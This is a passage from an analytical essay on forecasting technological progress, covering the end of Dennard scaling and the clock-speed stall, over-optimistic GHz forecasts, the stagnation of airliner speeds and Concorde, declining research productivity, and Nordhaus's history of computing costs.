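| Area of a transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
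| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 |

Under Dennard scaling, voltage falls with each generation of chips, which lets a chip of the same size hold twice as many transistors and run at a 43% faster clock speed without getting any hotter. If the voltage stays the same, the heat from each square millimetre roughly doubles every generation and is about 35 times higher after five generations.

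Chip makers did not follow Dennard's recipe exactly. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for years and then cut it quickly. According to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, a list that Intel supplied to the hardware site, the first Pentium of 1993 ran at 66 megahertz (MHz) and 5 volts, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 ran at 1.5 GHz and 1.7 volts. The clock speed rose 23-fold, but V² fell by a factor of 8.7, so power for a given capacitance rose only 2.6-fold. Much of the 1990s surge in clock speeds therefore depended on a voltage cut that engineers could not repeat. Going from 1.7 volts to 1 volt would reduce V² by less than another factor of three.

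### Leakage and the end of falling voltages

A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage. The supply voltage has to be well above the threshold for fast switching, so engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold. But a transistor never turns off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Even in an ideal conventional transistor at room temperature, the leakage rises tenfold for roughly every 60 millivolts the threshold drops. Better manufacturing cannot remove this limit, because it comes from the thermal energy of the electrons.

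The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a 15-year plan that more than 800 people from the world's chip industries helped to write, gives an idea of the scale of the problem. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) lists its targets for fast processors. Between 2001 and 2016, the supply voltage was to fall from 1.2 volts to 0.4, and the threshold voltage from 0.19 volts to 0.003, a level at which a transistor would hardly work as a switch. Leakage for a given width of transistor would rise a thousandfold.

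Current also leaked through the transistor's insulating layer, which was only a few atoms thick by then. Engineers had more success reducing this leakage. Slides by Moore (2003) describe an experimental insulator that cut it by a factor of more than 100. But no insulator could stop current from leaking through the switched-off transistor itself, and supply voltages have stayed at around 1 volt or somewhat higher.

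Once the voltage stops falling, a higher clock speed (f in the power equation) means more heat. A chip often also needs a higher voltage to run faster, and power rises with the square of the voltage (Naffziger, 2006). A processor that needs 10% more voltage to run 20% faster, for example, uses 45% more power.

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, because of its power consumption. Since about 2005 the fastest desktop processors have mostly stayed between 4 and 6 GHz. In 2011 enthusiasts ran an AMD processor at 8.4 GHz by cooling it with liquid helium and nitrogen, compared with 5 GHz on air. By 2025 the record for any processor was 9.12 GHz, about 1.5 times the speed of the fastest one on sale. In the 1990s clock speeds rose that much in about a year, so better cooling could only have postponed the slowdown a little.

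### The record from 1971 and from 1946

Intel introduced the 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, in November 1971. Intel (2003) gives its clock speed as 108 kilohertz (kHz), but other accounts give 740 kHz. By November 2004, the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz). Clock speed therefore rose 37% a year, doubling about every 2.2 years, if the 4004 ran at 108 kHz, or 30% a year if it ran at 740 kHz.

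The fastest processor on general sale in 2026 is still Intel's Core i9-14900KS of early 2024, at 6.2 GHz. Clock speeds have risen by about 2.3% a year since 2004, a rate at which they double every 31 years. The slope on a logarithmic chart, k, has been about one-fourteenth of what it was before 2004. Even these figures overstate recent progress, because 6.2 GHz is a "boost" speed that the chip reaches briefly on its best cores, while the Pentium 4 could run at 3.8 GHz continuously.

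The rise before 2004 was uneven too. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) reports that the clock speeds of Intel's leading processors rose quickly at first, flattened in the mid-1980s, and picked up again in the 1990s after a change in transistor technology. They increased 50-fold in the 1990s, or 48% a year. The slowdown began before 2004. The Pentium 4 passed 3 GHz in 2002 and took two more years to reach 3.8 GHz, a rise of about 12% a year.

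The microprocessor's second half-century began only in 2021, too recently to say much about it. Electronic computers have a longer record. ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania unveiled in 1946, had a 100 kHz clock. Fifty years later, Intel's leading processor ran at 200 MHz (Yu, 1996, *The Future of Microprocessors*).

| Period | Clock speed | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1996 | 100 kHz to 200 MHz | 16% |
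| 1996–2026 | 200 MHz to 6.2 GHz | 12% |
| 1996–2004 only | 200 MHz to 3.8 GHz | 45% |
| 2004–2026 only | 3.8 GHz to 6.2 GHz | 2.3% |

The formula for comparing half-centuries gives an acceleration of about 0.75, which means that the clock speeds of electronic computers have improved somewhat more slowly in their second half-century than in their first. The average improvement of 12% a year since 1996 combines about eight years of rapid growth with more than twenty years of almost none.

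The result also depends on the year of measurement. In 2004 the same formula gave an acceleration ratio of 2.4, which would have been a clear case of a technology improving faster after its first fifty years. The ratio fell below 1 around 2017, when the fastest desktop processors ran at about 5 GHz. Clock speeds changed little that year, but the pause had by then lasted long enough to offset the earlier surge in the average.

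Both starting points leave out faster machines. By Intel's figure, the 4004 ran hardly any faster than ENIAC had 25 years earlier, while the largest computers of its day were many times faster. Clock speeds rose only about 15% a year from the Cray-1 supercomputer, which ran at 80 MHz in 1976, to the Pentium 4 of 2004, so much of the microprocessor's rapid growth was catching up with bigger and more expensive computers. Likewise, Digital Equipment Corporation's Alpha processor reached about 500 MHz in 1996. If that is the midpoint, clock speeds rose about 19% a year in the first fifty years and 9% afterwards, which is a much sharper slowdown.

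### Forecasts of 10 GHz and beyond

Engineers had repeatedly underestimated clock speeds. In 1989 Gelsinger and others at Intel extrapolated twenty years of data and expected the processor of 2000 to run at 250 MHz, but the Pentium 4 ran at six times that speed. Gelsinger acknowledged this error at a chip design conference in February 2001 and then predicted that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform more than a trillion operations per second.

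He also warned that current trends implied power consumption far too high for any practical use. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported the best-known version of the warning, that if designs did not change, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface five years later. His figure of 20 to 30 GHz therefore depended on the industry solving a problem he had described as serious.

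Several other forecasts from these years were just as high.

- In late 2000 Intel expected processors of 2005 to run at 10 GHz and less than 1 volt, with at least 400 million transistors. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* found 8 to 10 GHz realistic, because the design before the Pentium 4 had raised its clock speed almost ninefold over its lifetime.
- In June 2001 Intel (2001) announced experimental transistors that would allow processors to approach 20 GHz in about 2007, again at less than 1 volt. Robert Chau, its director of transistor research, said that the pace of silicon development was accelerating.
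- Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001) reported a projection of 20 GHz or more within six years.
- An undated trade report from around 2003, Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors*, expected Intel to ship chips of 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade, with power consumption as the main obstacle.

Laboratory results made these numbers look plausible. Markoff (2002), in *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*, reported that part of an Intel processor had run at 10 GHz at room temperature, when the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 2.2 GHz. Transistor gates had also shrunk to 90 nanometres, well ahead of the 140 that the industry had forecast two years earlier. But the speed of individual transistors was no longer the main constraint, since Intel's experimental ones could already switch more than a trillion times per second.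 A small block running at 10 GHz was also little evidence that a whole chip of such blocks could get rid of its heat.

The more cautious forecasts were more accurate. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reports that the 1999 industry roadmap forecast a clock speed of 3.5 GHz for 2004. The 2001 edition's long-run forecasts were more ambitious.

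| Forecast | Target year | Expected clock speed | Fastest PC processor by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | 250 MHz | 1.5 GHz |
| Yu, 1996 | 2000 | 900 MHz | 1.5 GHz |
| Yu, 1996 | 2006 | 4 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Industry roadmap, 1999 | 2004 | 3.5 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Intel, 2000 | 2005 | 10 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Intel, 2001 | 2007 | almost 20 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20 to 30 GHz | under 4 GHz |
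| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | about 5 GHz |

Yu's forecast for 2006 looks remarkably accurate, but this was partly luck. He expected clock speeds to keep growing steadily, and his figure for 2000 was too low. Speeds then rose faster than he expected and stopped near the level he had predicted for 2006. A forecaster who took his success as evidence that the trend would continue would have badly overestimated speeds in 2016.

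The crucial assumption was that the supply voltage would keep falling. Intel's forecasts of 10 and 20 GHz both put it below 1 volt. Yu had expected it to fall to "well below 1 V" by 2006 and wrote that this would take breakthroughs. The drop from 1.2 to 0.4 volts projected in the roadmap would by itself have cut the energy of each switching operation to a ninth. Without that drop, a 28.8 GHz processor would have used nine times the planned switching power.

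Roadmap engineers did expect growth to slow. Previously, as Kahng explains, clock speeds had doubled with each generation because transistors became 1.4 times as fast and designers cut the number of switching steps per cycle by a factor of 1.4. But designers were running out of steps to cut, because a core needs about 14 to 16 basic gate delays per cycle to do useful work, and the circuits cannot produce a clean pulse below 6 to 8. The engineers therefore expected clock speeds to double about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that.

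They correctly expected a limit on clock speeds but identified the wrong one. The 2001 roadmap already treated power as a limit on chip size, but the 2007 edition was the first to list the maximum power a chip can dissipate among the reasons clock speeds could not keep doubling. That edition cut the expected growth rate to about 8% a year, still more than three times the actual rate since 2004.

The roadmap's numbers, including 28.8 GHz, may be better read as targets than as forecasts. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) describes the roadmap as predicting the industry's main trends over 15 years. But Kahng notes a tension between prediction and requirement, and explains that the engineers called a requirement with no known solution a "red brick". On that reading, anyone who used 28.8 GHz to forecast computing power would have assumed that the industry would solve a problem it did not yet know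 how to solve.

### Transistors, cores and specialised chips

Transistor counts kept doubling after clock speeds stalled, though this took a growing research effort. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. That is a doubling about every two years, or every 2.1 years counting only one piece. Gelsinger had found a doubling time of 1.96 years for Intel's processors up to 2000. The comparison mixes two kinds of chip, but it shows no sign that growth in transistor counts nearly stopped, as it did for clock speeds.

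The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have kept doubling for many decades without Dennard scaling, because the heat would eventually have melted the chips. This explains the decades before 2005 well, but transistor counts have kept doubling for about twenty years since Dennard scaling ended. Chip makers managed this by holding clock speeds down and leaving parts of a chip idle at any given moment (known as dark silicon).

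Chipmakers used many of the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip, partly because this can provide more computing for the same power. If slowing a core's clock to 80% lets it run at 80% of its voltage, the power equation shows that its power falls to 0.8³, or 51%. Two such cores use about as much power as the original one and together do up to 1.6 times as much work.

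Gelsinger made a related argument from Pollack's rule, an observation by the Intel engineer Fred Pollack that a new design's performance grows roughly with the square root of its area. Doubling the size of a core makes it about 1.4 times as fast. Adding a second core of the original size instead can nearly double the work done, if the work divides neatly between them.

IBM had a chip with two cores in 2001, and PC makers followed in 2005. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) projected that the number of cores would double with every generation of chips, which meant every two or three years. Desktop processors went from one core in 2004 to 24 in the Core i9-14900KS, doubling about every four and a half years.

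Extra cores do not help equally with every task. Amdahl's law gives the limit: if a share s of a program has to run one step at a time, then n cores speed it up by at most

1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If 10% of a program's running time on one core is spent on work that can't be split among cores, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. Doubling the clock speed could speed up nearly all of a program's calculations without any rewriting, although waits for data from memory reduced the benefit.

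Specialised chips gain more from parallel work because their designers build them for tasks that divide easily, such as drawing images or training AI models. Gelsinger recommended special-purpose circuits in 2001 because they do more work per watt. Blackwell runs at about 2 GHz, a clock speed that the Pentium 4 reached in 2001, but it performs many thousands of times as many operations per second, an improvement that a chart of clock speeds would not show.

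### Computations per joule

Improvement in energy efficiency slowed too, but much less than improvement in clock speed. In 2010 Jonathan Koomey reported that the number of computations computers performed per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, a pattern now known as Koomey's law. In 2016 he and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found a doubling time of about 2.6 years after 2000. Annual improvement had fallen from 55% to 31%, and k to about 60% of its earlier value.

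Dennard's arithmetic helps to explain both numbers. The energy of one switching operation is proportional to C × V². With full Dennard scaling, it falls to 0.7³, or 34%, in each generation. If a generation takes two years, efficiency then doubles every 1.3 years. If the voltage stays fixed, only the capacitance falls, and efficiency doubles every 3.9 years. Koomey's doubling time rose from near 1.3 years towards 3.9, as expected if voltages fell and then largely stopped falling. The fit is only suggestive, because his record starts with vacuum tubes, to which Dennard's analysis does not apply, and because better chip design also saved energy.

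Koomey's original trend had an R² above 0.98, but its slope still changed later. Trends in other technologies also changed slope despite their long records.

### What clock speed measured

Clock speed was a convenient metric because manufacturers published it for every chip, but it was never a direct measure of what a computer could do. The time a program takes is

number of instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

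and clock speed covers only the last term. In the 1990s, by Gelsinger's figures, the clock speed of Intel's processors rose 50-fold and their performance 75-fold. Engineers could also raise the clock speed without making the transistors any faster. Kahng attributes half of its growth to designers fitting fewer switching steps into each cycle, which means that each cycle also did less. Clock speed therefore overstated progress in transistors before 2004, and it has understated progress in computing since then, as chips do more work per cycle and on more cores.

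Gelsinger's forecast for 2010 covered transistor count, clock speed and operations per second, so its accuracy on the three metrics can be compared over the same period. He was right about the transistor count, since Intel sold a desktop processor with more than a billion transistors in 2010. His clock speed forecast was at least five times too high. Graphics chips passed a trillion operations per second, but Intel's general-purpose desktop processors did not. His forecasts were less accurate for metrics tied more closely to one particular way of making computers faster, which fits Muehlhauser's view that capabilities are easier to predict over the long term than particular technical solutions.

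The stop in clock speeds was more than an artefact of a bad metric. Some programs consist of long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra cores barely speed them up. Designers have kept raising the amount of work done per cycle, which helps somewhat, but users of these programs lost most of the yearly improvement they had come to expect.

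## Slowdowns from cost, weak demand and harder research

Processor clock speeds stalled because engineers could not get rid of the heat. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1958, even though faster flight was possible. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but too few people would pay what it cost. Progress in a technology can also slow because each improvement takes more research than the last and the research budget stops growing.

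### Aircraft speed records

The table starts with the Wright brothers' estimate that their first aeroplane flew through the air at 31 miles per hour (mph) in December 1903. Its speed over the ground was only 6.8 mph because it was flying into a strong wind. The other speeds in the table are official records, which exclude secret military flights and rocket planes.

| Year | Aircraft | Speed (mph) | Yearly rate since previous row |
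|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | 31 | |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | 127 | 15% |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | 267 | 7.7% |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 469 | 3.6% |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor (jet) | 606 | 4.4% |
| 1953 | F-100 Super Sabre | 755 | 2.8% |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 2,070 | 8.8% |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 2,193 | 0.5% |

The aircraft speed record rose by 6.6% a year from 1903 to 1953 and by 2.2% a year from 1953 to 2003. The formula for comparing half-centuries gives an acceleration of 0.33, meaning that aircraft speed improved about a third as fast in its second fifty years. The figure is 0.23 when measured to 2026, because nobody has beaten the SR-71 in fifty years. No rocket plane has flown faster than the X-15, which reached 4,519 mph in 1967 after a bomber carried it aloft and released it.

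In 1965 the same calculation would have suggested the opposite, that aviation was improving faster as it aged. The record had risen by 8.8% a year since 1953, which would have given an acceleration of 1.3.

Jets had made that surge possible. The speed record for piston-engined aircraft rose only from 469 mph in 1939 to 532 mph in 2017, or 0.16% a year, so without jets the trend would have ended a generation earlier.

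A forecaster in 1960 who applied the trend Lienhard later fitted to air transport, a 10.1-fold rise in speed every thirty years, to the 1959 record of 1,526 mph would have predicted about 15,400 mph for 1990. That is seven times the actual 1990 record and close to the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Lienhard's trend is steeper because it begins with the slow airships of 1884, but extending the aeroplane's own trend from 1903 to 1953 gives about 10,400 mph, still nearly five times too high.

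In 1979 Lienhard doubted that anyone still had much motivation to raise air speeds. He thought aircraft had become so fast that starting, stopping and turning determined how quickly a person could get somewhere. His rule applies only while engineers are trying to improve a metric, so the slowdown does not strictly contradict it. But a forecaster cannot tell from the rule when they will stop trying.

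### Why airliners stopped getting faster

The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 207 mph. The Boeing 707 of 1958 flew at 550 mph (885 km/h), according to energy and technology scholar Vaclav Smil in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore’s Curse*. Airliner speeds therefore rose by about 4.5% a year between the two. Smil finds that the Boeing 787 is only a few percent faster than the 707.

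MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* (2009) gives a higher cruising speed for the 707, 525 knots (604 mph), and puts later airliners at 480 to 510 knots, which would make them 3% to 9% slower than the 707. The sources probably define cruising speed differently, but by either definition airliners have gained almost no speed in nearly seventy years.

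Fuel is the main reason. The energy an aircraft needs for each mile is proportional to its drag, or air resistance. At a given altitude, drag rises roughly with the square of speed, as Slate explained in 2011, so flying 10% faster means about 21% more drag. Airliners can avoid part of this increase by flying higher, where the air is thinner. That stops working near the speed of sound, about 660 mph at cruising altitude, because shock waves form on the wings and drag rises steeply.

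Beyond the speed of sound, a wing produces about half as much lift for the same drag. In level flight, lift must equal the aircraft's weight, so a supersonic airliner has roughly twice the drag of an ordinary one of the same weight. Airliners can still fly faster than sound, but they need about twice the energy per mile to do so.

Engine makers also found that they could save fuel if aircraft flew more slowly. An engine wastes less energy when it produces the same thrust by pushing a lot of air slowly rather than a little air very fast. Modern engines therefore have large front fans that send up to 93% of the air around the core. Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor, told MIT School of Engineering that these engines work best at lower speeds. Slower aircraft can also have wings with less sweep, which makes them lighter and cheaper.

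Meanwhile, extra speed was worth less and less to passengers, because each equal percentage increase saves fewer hours. London to New York is about 3,450 miles. Doubling an airliner's speed from 275 to 550 mph saves 6.3 hours on that route, doubling it again saves 3.1 hours, and a third doubling saves 1.6. Flying faster also raises the fuel bill, and it doesn't shorten the trip to the airport.

### Concorde

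Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, when they expected it to cost £70 million. By 1976 the programme had cost between £1.5 billion and £2.1 billion, about seven to nine times the original estimate after adjusting for inflation. They had forecast sales of 350 aircraft but built 20, including prototypes, and only the two countries' national airlines bought any. The programme therefore cost at least £75 million per aircraft. Spread over 350 aircraft, the same £1.5 billion would have come to about £4 million each, not counting the cost of building the other 330.

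In the 1950s, an official British committee concluded that a supersonic airliner could compete because it would make more flights in a given time, provided that fuel remained a small part of its running costs. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, before Concorde had carried a paying passenger. Each aircraft also had only about a hundred seats across which to spread the cost of fuel.

Noise reduced the market further. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud boom, which Drela calls "pretty much a show-stopper" for supersonic airliners. Many countries banned supersonic flight over their land, which left Concorde mainly with routes across the Atlantic.

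British Airways announced in April 2003 that it would retire its seven Concordes, nearly three years after an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris and killed 113 people. According to Breaking Travel News' *Concorde* (2003), the airline blamed falling passenger revenue and rising maintenance costs, and the manufacturer had told it that the ageing aircraft would need still more maintenance. Travel Weekly's *End of an era for Concorde* reported a write-off of £84 million and more than 2.5 million passengers since 1976, or about 250 a day. AFP's *High costs, environmental worries leave Concorde with no descendants* (2003) reported that Concorde had never made much money, even when bankers and pop stars were buying tickets in the 1980s and 1990s.

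Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* puts more of the blame on governments. It argues that they commissioned large supersonic airliners before the technology was efficient enough, then removed the business case for better ones by banning supersonic flights over land. Boom is developing a supersonic airliner, so it has an interest in this explanation. The bans surely discouraged investment, but they can't explain why airlines also chose slightly slower subsonic aircraft, which no noise rule required.

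In aviation, lower fares won more customers than higher speeds, so engineers turned to fuel economy. A forecaster who measured fuel burned per passenger rather than speed would have seen continued progress after 1958.

### Research that gets harder

Even a technology with eager buyers can slow down if improving it takes more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep up progress in chips, crops, medicine and the economy as a whole. They define research productivity as the improvement rate divided by the number of researchers, which means that

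k = research productivity × number of researchers

For chips, they take k as a constant 0.35 a year, which doubles the transistor count every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, they divide the main firms' research spending by the wage of skilled workers. This gives a count of "effective" researchers, in which someone who earns twice that wage counts as two.

Between 1971 and 2014 the number of researchers behind Moore's law rose 18-fold while the rate of improvement, k, stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. To maintain that rate, the number of researchers had to grow by about 7% a year, doubling roughly every ten years. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort has to double every 13 years to maintain the same growth rate.

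One proposed explanation for a decline in research productivity is that, as knowledge accumulates, researchers need a longer education before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones makes this argument in *The Burden of Knowledge*. Others blame the way science is organised and a lack of real competition between ideas. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) reviews Jones's explanation but disputes that there has been a decline.

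We can use the chip figures to estimate what would happen if the number of researchers stopped growing. Assume that productivity falls because engineers have already made the easier improvements, so that it depends on the level reached rather than on the date. In the chip data, productivity halved with roughly every 36-fold rise in the transistor count. If the number of researchers is then frozen for t years,

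doubling time = 2 × (1 + 0.067t) years

| Years after the freeze | Doubling time | Transistor count, frozen effort | Transistor count, growing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 14 | 32 |
| 20 | 4.7 years | 81 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 7.4 years | about 840 | about 1 million |

If the number of researchers were frozen, chips would keep improving, but the doubling time would start to lengthen immediately, by about seven weeks for each year of the freeze. After forty years, chips would have about a thousandth as many transistors as on the old trend, even without budget cuts or physical limits.

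Effort can't grow by 7% a year forever. If the total workforce grows by 1% a year, the share of it working on chips doubles every 12 years. Sooner or later the growth in effort must slow, and the improvement rate will fall with it unless research becomes more productive. A straight line on a logarithmic chart gives no warning of this, because the chart does not show the effort behind the line. (The same problem applies to AI trends that depend on rising spending.)

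### How well the measures hold up

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) objects that the result depends on what counts as an idea. In chip research, Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity in the same data would have risen about 64,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues also use a different definition for medicine, where life expectancy rises in roughly equal steps. There they count years of life saved instead of percentage growth.

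This objection is a good reason not to take the paper's title literally. Bloom and colleagues concede that ideas have no natural unit and that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But someone extrapolating an exponential trend needs to know just that, so the objection matters little here. In their reply to Guzey and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues add that if even improving by the same absolute amount each year takes exponentially more research, exponential growth must be harder still.

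The count of researchers is more doubtful. Large chip firms also do research on other things, and when Bloom and colleagues try to exclude that research, the increase falls from 18-fold to 8-fold. The wage adjustment may also miss changes in talent. Guzey and colleagues point out that Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned only 1.22 times the average male graduate's salary at Hewlett-Packard in 1976. If people like him have since moved into software, the chip industry might need many more researchers to do the same work. A few more assumptions of this kind can make the whole increase disappear, although Guzey and colleagues consider it implausible that the true number of researchers stayed constant.

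An 8-fold increase still means effort grew by about 5% a year. With that growth rate, the calculation above would give a doubling time of 3.9 years instead of 4.7 twenty years after a freeze, so the trend would still slow, but less sharply.

The evidence for the whole economy is weaker because Bloom and colleagues measure its progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. That measure is a poor guide to how fast technologies improve. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, according to Guzey and colleagues, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

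Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked US firms' patents over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but productivity growth fell over the period after adjusting for patenting. They conclude that less fruitful research did not cause the productivity slowdown. This challenges the claim about the whole economy more than the claim about chips, because a patent need not represent any fixed percentage improvement in performance.

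Harder research also need not slow progress. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that people also get better at finding ideas and put more effort into looking for them, and that growth depends on whether this makes up for the added difficulty. The post adds that growth has sped up over the long run, which suggests that it usually has. Chip progress kept up for decades as research got harder, but only because firms kept hiring more researchers.

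### Smil's case that computing is an exception

Smil argues that Moore's law has given people unrealistic expectations of technology in general. As evidence, he cites rates of improvement for the things modern life depends on.

| Metric | Period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| US corn yields | since 1950 | 2% |
| Efficiency of steam turbine generators | 20th century | 1.5% |
| Indoor lighting, lumens per watt | 1881–2014 | 2.6% |
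| Outdoor lighting, lumens per watt | 1881–2014 | 3.1% |
| Fuel economy of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% |
| Energy used per tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% |

He gives a rate of 46% a year for chips, based on a doubling every 18 months. (This is the continuous growth rate, k. The ordinary yearly increase would be 59%.) Most of his other rates are between 1.5% and 3%, so he concludes that innovation outside microchips is slower by an order of magnitude.

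Some of these averages cover periods in which improvement slowed. Guzey and colleagues found that the crop yields in Bloom's data rose by about the same amount each year. If corn yields rose this way while growing an average of 2% a year from 1950 to 2014, their annual growth would have fallen from about 4% to about 1%. The turbine figure depends on the starting point. Growth of 1.5% a year for a century multiplies efficiency by 4.4, which implies that Smil started from plants less than 10% efficient. Starting from the 1902 plant in Lienhard's data, which was far more efficient, gives only about 0.4% a year.

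Smil still draws too sharp a contrast between chips and everything else. Lienhard's table shows that radio and particle accelerators, before the microchip existed, improved at rates not far below Smil's figure for chips. But those rates come from the most advanced equipment of the day, and harvests and power stations may never have been able to improve that fast.

The best reply to Smil, made in The Roots of Progress' *Technological stagnation*, is that inventors constantly move to new frontiers, so it is unfair to leave out the current frontier and then complain that the rest is slow. Electric power was a fast-growing field in the early 1900s, but nobody should expect it to still be one. On this view, Smil's examples show that mature technologies improve slowly, but not how fast a new one will improve.

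The essay nevertheless concludes that progress has slowed since about 1970. Earlier periods had revolutions in manufacturing, farming, energy, transport and medicine at the same time, while the latest has had only one, in computing and communications. The economist Robert Gordon takes a similar view, and Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly* (2019) describes computing power as the only notable exception after 1970.

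This claim is about how many fields are advancing quickly, and individual fields need not advance at 2% a year. By Smil's own figures, for example, the speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6% a year between the ocean liners of 1900 and the Boeing 707 of 1958, about twice as fast as most of the technologies on his list improved, but it has hardly risen since.

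## How old technologies have sped up

Computing, solar power and space launch each improved slowly for decades before speeding up. Computing sped up because electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators, solar power because manufacturers began making far more panels, and space launch because a new company built rockets under contracts that rewarded low costs.

### Electronic computers replace calculators

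Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of computation from 1850 to 2006, taking 1850 as the birth of modern computing. He scored 253 devices by how quickly they did standard tasks, with a score of 1 for a person who, calculating by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He then calculated the cost per unit of speed, including both the price of the machine and the cost of running it.

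After adjusting for inflation, the cost fell about seven-trillion-fold, but hardly any of the fall came before the Second World War. A statistical test put the most likely break in the trend in 1944, though the data can't clearly distinguish that year from nearby ones. The table converts Nordhaus's continuous rates (k) into year-on-year falls.

| Period | k | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
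|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 0.451 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 0.425 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 0.363 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 0.216 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.743 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 46% | 1.1 years |

The first rate is so low that Nordhaus could not distinguish it from zero. When he compared typical machines from different periods instead, he found gains of around 3% a year before the 1940s, about the same as productivity growth in the whole economy. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier version of the study, put the total gain in the century before the war at perhaps tenfold.

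Mechanical calculation had advanced little by 1946. In a contest in Tokyo that year, a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five events. The abacus user added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the calculator operator took 120.

Electronic machines were faster because only electrons move in a vacuum tube, while a mechanical calculator has to turn a wheel and a relay has to move a metal contact. The typical machine in Nordhaus's data ran at less than one cycle per second between 1900 and 1939, 25,000 in the 1940s and 180,000 in the 1950s.

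The early figures are rough. Nordhaus found price and performance data he considered reasonably reliable for only 12 devices from before 1940, and estimates of early machines' performance differ by up to a factor of three. But an error of that size, spread over the 95 years before 1945, would change the yearly rate by only about 1.2 percentage points, far too little to create the break. He also checked the long chain of different tests behind his index by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person on this test, compared with 410 billion in his index.

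In the 1940s, a change of method accelerated a function, computation. Lienhard's replacement rule would not count this as an acceleration. The break also came at least forty years after the fifty-year mark, which was 1900 if computing is counted from 1850. On Nordhaus's fitted trend, about nine-tenths of the improvement between 1900 and 1950 came in the last five years.

The second acceleration, around 1985, is harder to classify because part of it may be another replacement. The typical machine of the 1980s in Nordhaus's data has half as much memory as the typical machine of the 1970s, which suggests that small personal computers were displacing larger ones in his sample. But microprocessors had been on sale since 1971, so part of the acceleration may also be one method improving faster as it matured. Nordhaus could not explain why progress had slowed before this acceleration.

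More recent studies find that progress has slowed again, but disagree about when. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years (78% a year) over the previous quarter-century, but only every 10 to 16 years (15% to 26% a year) since about 2008. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) also took new types of chip and cloud computing into account, and dated the slowdown to the mid-2010s. AI Impacts' date may be earlier partly because its study measured only the theoretical peak speed of processors and scores on one benchmark.

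### Did information technology grow faster than exponentially?

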